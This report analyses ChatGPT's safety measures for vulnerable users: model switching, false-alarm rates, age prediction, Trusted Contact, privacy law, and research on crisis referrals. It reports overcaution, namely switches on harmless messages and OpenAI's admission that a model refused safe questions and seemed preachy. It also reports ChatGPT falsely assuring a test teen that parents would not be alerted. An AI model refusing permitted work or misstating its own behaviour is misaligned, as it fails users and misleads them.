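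The switching mattered more to people who had chosen older models, which OpenAI has gradually withdrawn. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5 models. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably several hundred thousand people. ChatGPT had already been switching some of their messages to another model, and after the retirement other models permanently handled all of them.

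The release notes up to May 2026 do not record an end to safety switching. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that month, describes the company's newer approach and does not mention moving users to another model. It describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over a conversation and to answer more carefully, with the help of the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI reports that its measure of safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it doesn't give the starting point.

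### What users objected to

Users complained most often that the switch overrode a choice they had paid for. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers could not turn the switching off and found it hard to tell when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Lex argued that giving customers a different model from the one they selected might break Australian consumer law.

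The secrecy made this worse. A small label naming the model would disclose a switch without revealing the reason for it, whereas a banner about distress could embarrass someone who was only venting. Some replies later carried such a label, but users still couldn't refuse the switch. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users complained of answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini".

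They also described switches after harmless messages, such as complaints about work, romantic language and fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users, and others who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, said the changes made it harder to use. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against people with mental illness. This is a serious objection to a system for protecting vulnerable users, because the users who talk most about their feelings are likely to be switched by mistake most often.

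False alarms could also make the detector less useful. The Nexus example suggests that a user could avoid the switch by leaving out the friendly words. If people learn to hide emotion from ChatGPT to keep the model they like, some will also hide signs of danger. There is no evidence yet on how many have done so.

### Whether the newer models were colder

Many users said that a switch replaced a warm model with a cold one. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether OpenAI's newer models were less empathetic. They wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and the small GPT-5-mini. A language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

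| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, and the averages understate how much. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 on crisis recognition during the first disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding harmful advice, while GPT-4o scored 9.68. Even when ChatGPT is right to switch models, the reply may therefore be better at recognising a crisis but more likely to contain harmful advice.

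These results do not show that users imagined the change of tone. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how warm the models are by default. They scored whether a reply recognised and validated feelings, and a reply can do that in a stiff or formulaic way. They used one model throughout each conversation, so they did not test a sudden change partway. They also did not test the safety model that Lex identified.

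OpenAI accepted part of the complaint when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. It said that the previous model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and could seem "overly cautious or preachy" on sensitive subjects.

### Why forum complaints can't show how most users reacted

The Reddit session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. We can't infer from them what share of users disliked the switch, because people who post in a forum about OpenAI are unusually interested in its products. The Decoder points out that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models, and many do not know how a "standard" mode differs from a "reasoning" one.

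The lack of notice biases the complaints further. Someone who got a better reply from a different model without knowing it had no reason to post praise for the router. People who had chosen GPT-4o for its style were the most likely to notice the change and resent it. The bias could also run the other way, since a person in despair who found the new reply cold may have closed the app without telling anyone. Bellan (2025) described the reactions as mixed in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

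The complaints are still evidence that ChatGPT switched models on harmless messages, since several people independently described it. To find out how often this happened, OpenAI would need to draw a random sample of switched messages and have people check whether they were harmless. It could also survey users who had been switched and similar users who had not.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector would have produced many of the switches that users complained about. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, which compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

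To show the size of the problem, the table applies the hypothetical detector from the start of this report, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, to a million users at two base rates. The lower rate, 0.15%, is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The higher rate, 1%, is close to the share of Ash conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk.

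| | Base rate of 0.15% | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 9,000 |
| Missed | 150 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 48% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in both columns, because nearly everyone in both groups is not at risk. The second group simply has more real cases for the detector to find. Another way to see this is through odds, the number of people at risk for each person who is not:

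odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a person is at risk by 90. Those odds rise from about 1:666 to 1:7 in the general assistant, and from 1:99 to nearly even in the specialist service. A flag is equally informative in both places, but people in the specialist service were more likely to be at risk to begin with.

The same detector's flags are therefore correct more often in a specialist service than in a general assistant, although it misses one in ten people at risk in both. To match the specialist's 48%, the general assistant would need a detector that wrongly flags only about 0.15% of people who are not at risk, instead of 1%.

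This advantage depends on the detector being equally specific in both places, which is doubtful. Users of an emotional-support app often talk about sadness, and a sad message is easier to mistake for a suicidal one than a spreadsheet question is. If specificity in the specialist service fell to about 93%, only 12% of its flags would be right, the same as in the general assistant. A company that has tested its detector on ordinary conversations therefore has to measure specificity again in the emotional-support app.

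False alarms are even more common when a single message can trigger the switch. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, only about 4% of this detector's flags would be right. If each message carried the same independent risk of error, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one mistaken switch. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among people who write about their feelings, which fits the complaints on Reddit.

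### Matching the response to the error rate

Whether a 12% hit rate is acceptable depends on how the system responds to a flag. In the general assistant above, the detector wrongly flags about 7.4 people for each person it correctly flags. Responding does more good than harm only if the average benefit to someone at risk is more than 7.4 times the average harm to someone who isn't. In the specialist service, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the harm.

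More careful wording easily passes this test, because it barely inconveniences someone like the crime novelist who asks about poisons. A forced transfer to another app is much more disruptive, since the person has to start again there and may resent being treated as a patient.

A transfer does not reliably save the person it is meant for. Most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, some will refuse to move, and nobody has shown how much a transfer helps the rest. The average benefit could therefore be small, so the chance of saving a life may not outweigh annoying any number of novelists with mistaken transfers. Repeated false alarms might also teach people to stop confiding in the assistant at all.

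ChatGPT's switch falls between these two responses. It is mild in design, because it keeps the conversation in one place and lasts for a single message. For someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, however, it was closer to a forced transfer. Even without a more accurate detector, OpenAI could have made the switch less disruptive for these users by naming the new model in the chat and matching the old one's tone.

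A company can also use more than one threshold. Most detectors produce a score, so a low score could lead to more careful wording, and only a very high one to anything intrusive. People could also check the flags before the company acts on them. OpenAI does this before it warns parents that a teenager may be at risk of serious self-harm, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). If reviewers correctly judged 95% of the flags in the general assistant, they would keep about 1,280 real cases and only 500 false alarms, raising the share of correct flags from 12% to 72%.

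But reviewers would have to read more than 11,000 flagged conversations for every million users, and each extra check can screen out real cases. Strong responses, such as alerting a parent, can fail to happen even when the danger is plain. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived.

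The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 are a gentler response, since they lead to a more careful reply rather than a different model or a phone call. But they are only mild if they are accurate and don't last too long. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT more guarded in every related conversation until the summary expires, whereas a mistaken model switch affects one message.

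## Age prediction, Trusted Contact and the privacy cost of finding vulnerable users

ChatGPT's model switching and safety summaries react to what someone writes in a conversation, but OpenAI has also tried to identify who needs protection before a crisis begins. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated from people's behaviour whether they are under 18. Since May, adults have been able to use Trusted Contact to name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems suicidal. Age prediction can protect people who would never ask for it, but it draws conclusions about users without their agreement. Trusted Contact leaves users to decide who hears about a crisis, so it only helps those who have set it up.

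### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

ChatGPT's age prediction model considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts. A new account used mostly after school for algebra probably looks like a teenager's, but it could belong to a teacher. The estimate can also change, so ChatGPT may reclassify someone it has treated as an adult for months.

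Users the model judges to be under 18 move to ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this as a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers rather than a separate model. These limit graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Users keep their accounts, and OpenAI says it won't show them ads. Parents can get alerts only if their account is linked to the teen's. Common Sense Media's testers detected no difference between replies to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

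An adult misclassified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an identity verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting someone's age once Persona has verified it. People who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can therefore stop it only by providing stronger evidence of their age, and some can't do that because OpenAI doesn't offer verification on every account. Because of a bug, the mobile apps have also shown the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it.

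TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a Reddit user who would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. This fear has some basis. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor that reviewed age appeals might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. Biometric Update notes that Roblox, Substack and Reddit also use Persona, so one company handles sensitive documents for many services. Deleting the documents after a week limits how much a thief could take at once.

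### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI has published no error rates for age prediction, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The only available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Keegan summarises in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The report found that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would leave those minors in the adult version. The figure dates from OpenAI's planning for an "adult mode" with erotic content, and the system may have improved since.

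The only evidence about adults mistaken for minors comes from complaints, which can't show how common the mistake is. Without that rate, nobody outside OpenAI can judge the system. A detector that catches 88% of minors might misclassify 2% of adults or 20%, and the higher rate would push far more adults towards a selfie or an ID check.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved the accounts to the teen version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues that a week is a long time for a child to go without the teen version's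 protections.

A few new accounts can't establish an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. But OpenAI said in January that ChatGPT would default to the safer version when a user's age was uncertain, and it is hard to see how the system could have had enough evidence that these users were adults.

The failure is also odd from a privacy point of view. OpenAI studies when people log on, which most of them never think of as a clue to their age, yet its system did not act when users stated their age. Some people who write "I'm 13" are adults drafting a story or helping a child with homework, so ChatGPT shouldn't automatically reclassify everyone who writes it. It could ask whether the statement is true and reclassify those who say yes. That would miss teenagers who lie, but it would need no new data about anyone.

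### How Trusted Contact works

An adult who wants a trusted contact opens ChatGPT's settings, enters the person's name, email address and preferably phone number, and ticks a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* suggests talking to the person first and offers wording for the conversation. The contact must also be an adult and has a week to accept. Each user can have only one trusted contact, and the feature isn't available on accounts provided through a workplace or university.

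Software then looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company aims to finish each review within an hour. If the reviewers agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

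The message gives the user's name, says they discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and encourages the contact to get in touch. It includes no part of the conversation. It says that the system may have misjudged the situation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers see a conversation under this feature only after the user has received the warning. This is more open than the unannounced model switches of 2025, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the user can still stop an alert after the warning appears.

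The trigger may have become narrower. At launch, OpenAI said that the system looked for users who might have discussed harming themselves, but its help page now mentions only suicide. Many people who injure themselves do not want to die. It is unclear whether telling ChatGPT about such self-injury would still trigger an alert, and anyone who enrolled in May for that purpose would need to know.

### A feature that few people had seen

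In September, four months after the launch, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that Trusted Contact was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

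OpenAI described adoption as "good" but gave no number. The feature can't help anyone who hasn't enrolled. If 5% of adults had a contact, and they were as likely as others to reach a crisis, OpenAI would have nobody to alert in 95% of crises.

Suggesting Trusted Contact during a crisis is also late, because the user would have to choose someone, send an invitation and hope that the person accepted it that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. A question at sign-up, like the emergency contact question on a doctor's form, would do this without revealing anything about the person answering.

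The idea of a trusted contact appeals to some of the people it is meant for. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts. They wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they were already in peer support groups and knew how much other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to name a contact. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden, and naming a friend to be alerted may feel like burdening that friend further.

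### Five separate costs

Both features intrude on users' privacy, but in different ways.

| Privacy cost | Age prediction | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning | Account history, hours of use and topics | Messages, for signs of suicide |
| An inference about the user | Probably under 18 | Possibly suicidal |
| Human review | None that OpenAI describes | Trained staff assess flagged conversations |
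| Disclosure to others | None by itself, but linked parents may get alerts | A short message to the chosen contact |
| People saying less | Some may avoid topics that make them look young | Some may hide suicidal thoughts |

ChatGPT looks for signs of suicide when it decides how to reply, whether or not the user has enrolled in Trusted Contact. Users who enroll mainly agree to the alert sent to their contact and the review that precedes it, so they can choose whether the feature involves another person.

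The inferences also differ in how much harm they could do. Being mistaken for a 17-year-old is annoying, but a record of possible suicidal intent could hurt a parent's case in a custody dispute if it were disclosed. The Nation (2025) notes that therapy notes have a legal privilege that chatbot transcripts lack. It warns that survivors of sexual assault may avoid chatbots for fear that a lawyer will use their words against them.

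As with the school services' alerts, telling a parent can put a teenager in danger. Common Sense Media's testers played one teenager who had an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. Trusted Contact avoids this problem because adult users choose who is notified. A teenager with linked accounts can't choose a different relative, and may not know whether a parent will be alerted. In one test, ChatGPT assured a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although parental alerts were on.

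The alerts that arrived were too few and too vague to justify much loss of privacy. Before the teen version launched, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account. Psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough to warrant crisis resources. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, a similar account with 450 prompts also produced two alerts, both within an hour. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more as the discussions continued. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which could explain some of the missed alerts on new accounts but not all.

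Reporting a user to the police is the most drastic option. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to law enforcement but was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. For teenagers, the company has said it may contact the authorities if someone's life is in danger and it can't reach a parent.

A company could also use what it learns for other purposes. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless someone opts out, and that settings for personalised ads were on by default in new teen accounts. The testers saw no ads, and OpenAI's help pages rule them out for teenagers, but its legal documents contain no such promise. If OpenAI already uses safety signals only for safety, a rule requiring it to do so would add little burden.

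### Whether people say less when someone may be watching

Chatbots appeal to people partly because conversations with them seem private. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), people described telling AI things they keep from others, such as feelings about their sexuality or wrongs they had done. One autistic respondent used AI to plan replies in conversations but rarely told people about their diagnosis. The woman NPR described, who had messaged ChatGPT for months, had not told her therapist that she was suicidal. An alert might have brought her help, but with alerts switched on, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

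Nobody appears to have measured whether ChatGPT's users say less about suicide because of Trusted Contact or parental alerts. The closest experiments come from other settings. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, showed sadness more intensely, and seemed more willing to open up. If believing that a person is listening makes people less open, knowing that staff may read a conversation could do the same.

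A randomised trial gives a rough estimate of how much confidentiality matters to teenagers. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997), 562 high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Among students who heard a promise, 72% would return to the doctor if it was unconditional, compared with 62% if it included exceptions, as the law usually requires.

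If chatbots had a similar effect, an honest warning about alerts would put off about one teenager in ten. But the students were only saying what they would do with a doctor, and the study is almost thirty years old. The effect could be smaller with ChatGPT, because people forget settings they chose months earlier. It could also be larger among those in danger, because they have the most to hide.

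More recent research on mental health tools shows that people worry about privacy but offers less evidence of what they withhold as a result. *Factors Influencing the Initiation and Continued Engagement of Digital Mental Health Tools*, a systematic review, found privacy concerns in 15 studies, including fears that an organisation offering a tool could see what its members wrote. For some people, anonymity was a main reason for using a tool. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, users protected themselves by asking generic questions or avoiding the word "I". A detector that relies on explicit personal statements could miss these users, and a chatbot would be less able to give them a useful answer.

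OpenAI could measure the effect by inviting a random half of willing adults to set up a trusted contact now and the rest three months later. Software could count how often each group mentioned low mood or suicidal thoughts. Fewer mentions in the group invited first would be hard to interpret, because people who had talked to a friend might need ChatGPT less. Researchers would also have to ask participants whether they had held anything back.

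### European law on inferred health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing data about health, including mental health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The protection extends to conclusions that a company draws from other information. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of someone's partner was sensitive because it could reveal their sexual orientation. Two years later, it ruled that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine counted as health data, even if it wasn't certain that the customer would be the one taking it. By this standard, a flag that someone may be suicidal is almost certainly health data, even if the flag is wrong.

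The exceptions fit Trusted Contact better than general scanning. One is explicit consent, which people can give when they enrol but probably don't give by merely accepting ChatGPT's terms. Another covers emergencies, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most people who write about suicide are able to. A third covers substantial public interests, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. Facebook excluded the EU when it introduced software in 2017 to look for suicide risk in users' posts.

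OpenAI's help page on Trusted Contact gives a legitimate interest in users' safety as the legal basis for processing the contact's details. This is a valid basis for holding a friend's email address, but it is not one of the exceptions for health data. The page gives no legal basis for inferring that the user may be suicidal. OpenAI may have one, perhaps the consent box, but users in France or Germany can't find it on this page.

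Age is not specially protected data, so predicting it is legally easier. OpenAI still has to justify the processing, and users can object to it by email. ID checks raise a harder legal question because software that matches a selfie to a passport photo may be processing biometric data, which is specially protected.

### The gaps in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. HIPAA normally protects the record when someone tells a psychologist that they want to die, but not when they type the same words into ChatGPT on their own account, because OpenAI is not treating them or working for anyone who is. Saltz and Leibowicz mention HIPAA as an obstacle to asking users about past suicide attempts, but for a consumer assistant the bigger problem is that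 HIPAA normally doesn't protect the answer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to report breaches. Neither power stops a general assistant from inferring that a user has a mental illness.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by algorithm. Residents can sue under the act. A company needs a person's consent to collect this information unless it must do so to provide a service the person asked for. Courts have not settled whether screening everyone for suicide risk falls under that exception.

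California holds companies that offer mental health apps to the same medical confidentiality rules as healthcare providers, but only if they market the app as a mental health service. A general assistant that is not marketed that way is not subject to these stricter duties, and device law works similarly.

### What specialist apps know

A specialist app doesn't have to infer much, because people reveal a good deal by signing up. They expect to discuss their mental health there, so they are less likely to be surprised when the app responds to it. But the app's customer list is sensitive in a way that a list of ChatGPT's billion users is not, because knowing that someone uses an app for eating disorders reveals a probable diagnosis.

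Two online therapy services show what can go wrong, although neither relied on a chatbot. In 2023, the FTC accused BetterHelp of sharing users' email addresses and information from its health questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, after promising to keep such information private. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. In Finland, a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of the psychotherapy company Vastaamo. In 2020 he demanded money from individual patients and published therapists' notes online.

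Moving vulnerable users to a specialist could therefore reduce their privacy further. The general assistant would have inferred that someone was depressed, and the specialist and perhaps its advertisers would then learn it too. A referral that only names the service and leaves the user to find it can avoid some of this. A handoff that includes a summary of the conversation saves the user from explaining everything again, but a company should send the summary only after showing it to the user and getting their agreement.

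### Detecting risk without keeping a record

An assistant can check a message for danger, adjust its reply and discard the result, leaving no separate label that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. This works best when the message needs no history to understand, such as the job applicant's plain statement that they want to die. It would miss a danger that becomes clear only over weeks, which is why OpenAI's safety summaries need a record.

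A company that discards the label still has the conversation. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days after a user clears them, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons. Those exceptions can be broad. For several months in 2025, a US court in a copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. A system without records is also harder to audit, because nobody can check past flags for mistakes. A company could instead keep daily totals and have clinicians read conversations from a sample of users who consent, as Slingshot did with Ash.

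Privacy and safety conflict most directly when someone wants a disclosure erased. One of Common Sense Media's testers, posing as a 13-year-old, described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure and wants ChatGPT to treat such requests as a possible sign of danger. That is right for a child with signs of psychosis. An adult who regrets confiding in a chatbot has a much stronger claim to have the record deleted, and if a company refused, other people would have a good reason not to confide in its chatbot.

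### Letting users write their own profile

An opt-in profile replaces the company's guess with the user's own standing instructions, such as a request from someone with OCD not to be reassured about germs. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could ask never to see calorie counts, without mentioning a diagnosis. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* recommends that chatbots also show users what they have inferred about them and how, so that users can control what is stored. ChatGPT already does a little of this by displaying the user's age category in its settings.

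Profiles would miss many people in a first episode of mania or psychosis, who don't know that they are ill. They can also be risky at home, because a controlling partner who picks up the phone could read them. And, as Trusted Contact shows, they would be of little use to people who never hear of them.

### Protecting everyone

A company can protect vulnerable users without intruding on anyone's privacy to find them if it gives all its users the same protection. This is practical when the protection hardly inconveniences adults who don't need it, as when ChatGPT suggests a break after several hours, mentions a crisis line when someone talks of suicide, or doesn't claim to have feelings. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that protective defaults work far better than tools that parents have to find and switch on.

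Other protections would also restrict adults, such as a novelist who wants a violent scene. Common Sense Media proposes that OpenAI treat all users as minors until they verify that they are adults. This would stop a 13-year-old from getting the adult version by typing a false birth year, but OpenAI would have to ask hundreds of millions of adults for a selfie or an ID, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

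Under a less intrusive rule, OpenAI would ask for proof of age only when someone requests clearly adult content, such as sexual roleplay. Most people would never be asked, and OpenAI would not need to study when they log on. It would still have to decide how much violence or frank discussion of dieting to allow by default, and strict limits would affect some adults with good reasons to ask.

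## Whether people accept referral to human help

However a company identifies its vulnerable users, it usually tells them to seek help from a person. This works only if four things happen: the chatbot shows a referral, such as a crisis line number, the user agrees to try it, the user makes contact, and the contact helps. A safety test that checks whether the number appeared measures only the first. Researchers have studied the other three much less, and mostly in people in mental distress. Their results can't show whether, for example, someone with dementia would follow a chatbot's advice to ring a relative before sending money to a stranger.

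### What people did after talking to a chatbot in a crisis

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis what they did next. They recruited 53 American adults through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America in May and June 2025. Each person wrote about their most memorable such conversation, and two-thirds described one with ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the accounts by hand.

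| What people did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

These figures measure contact. 38% of people went on to seek help from another person. One of them was desperate at the start of the conversation, calmed down, and called their regular therapist in the morning. Ajmani and colleagues consider going to sleep a worse result than seeking help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is plausible for someone exhausted in the middle of the night, but going to sleep doesn't show that the person was safe the next day.

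None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead. The researchers conclude that helpline referrals from chatbots do not lead people to use helplines, but their sample is too small to establish that, since the true share who call could still be as high as about 6%. The share could be higher among people who were given a number, because they may be only some of the 53. The researchers did not collect transcripts and do not report how many there were. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts, so some of the others may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them.

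The study also can't show that the chatbot caused anyone to seek help, because it had no comparison group and some of these people might have called a friend anyway. The respondents were volunteers, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. People a chatbot had failed badly may have been less likely to take part.

### Why users reject the advice

About a third of the respondents turned to a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, and a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. A referral sends these people back to the kind of contact they were trying to avoid. Another third said no professional or friend was available at the time.

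Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied what happens when a chatbot declines to continue with a sensitive subject. These refusals often end with advice to seek professional help. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

Several users found the advice too generic to be useful. One had remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one. A woman with a disability found suggestions such as taking a walk outside upsetting because they didn't account for what she could do. Others felt abandoned, and one said it was like losing a friend. A clinician worried that a reply with only a crisis number could make people feel that "the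 AI is hanging up on them".

The woman with a disability was also afraid of 988. She worried that a call could bring the police to her door, and said that the service had once checked her location. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, 988 generally routes calls to a local centre by the caller's approximate location, and plans to do the same for texts by April 2027. Routing calls this way is different from sending someone to find the caller, which happens rarely. But Saltz and Leibowicz report that such "active rescue" can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, so knowing that it is rare may not reassure them.

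Some people change their minds later. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but he came to think the advice was right and wished he had listened sooner. Another understood that the referral was a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help.

These interviews show whether users agreed with a referral and why, but six people are too few to show how common each reaction is. In the survey, users rated examples of such replies slightly harmful on average (3.64 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4), while professionals rated them 4.07. The researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings may be too harsh.

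### The Koko trial

If people turn down help for particular reasons, a chatbot could try to address those reasons. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested this on Koko, an anonymous network where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. In a separate survey, Koko users were about 18 years old on average.

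In August and September 2017, Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. A classifier looked for posts that suggested a crisis, and human moderators judged the unclear ones. It flagged 1,580 people, who all saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. In the control group, 805 people then carried on using Koko as usual.

The bot asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services. Anyone who did not answer "very likely" saw a menu of common reasons for holding back and could tap on one to read a short reply. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for instance, learned that this happened in fewer than 1% of cases. Among people in this group who later answered the follow-up question, only 22% had said they were very likely to use a service. The rest gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

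| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share |
|---|---|
| Just wanted to chat | 53% |
| Didn't want the police called | 43% |
| Thoughts felt too intense | 31% |
| Didn't trust professionals | 20% |
| Didn't have a phone | 14% |

At least five hours later, Koko asked all participants whether they had tried any of the services. Only 41% replied. Of those, 48.9% in the group with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. If everyone who did not reply had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a service for every 23 who went through the extra step.

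People's stated intentions were a poor guide to whether they later reported using a service. Of those who had said they were very likely to use one, 69% reported doing so, compared with 43% of the others. Because the others were a much larger group, they made up about seven in ten of the people in the treatment group who reported using a service. A chatbot that takes the first "no" as final would therefore give up on many people who might still seek help.

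The result relies on self-reports that nobody checked against the crisis services' records. A "yes" could mean a long talk with a counsellor or a quick look at a website. People who had just answered questions about their reluctance may also have felt more pressure to say yes. Of the people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis, 41% later reported using a crisis service, about the same share as among everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis, but they may instead have been counting something much weaker than contact with a counsellor.

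It is also unclear which part of the extra step worked. The control group was never asked how likely they were to use a service, so the question alone might have caused the difference. People who read more of the replies were no more likely to report using a service. Morris co-founded Koko, which gave him a stake in a good result.

In the group with the extra step, 18.5% reported using a crisis text line and only 5.2% reported using a suicide hotline. This fits with how many people just wanted to chat, and suggests that a chatbot should offer a way to text as well as a number to call when it refers someone to help.

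### A Dutch trial that counted clicks

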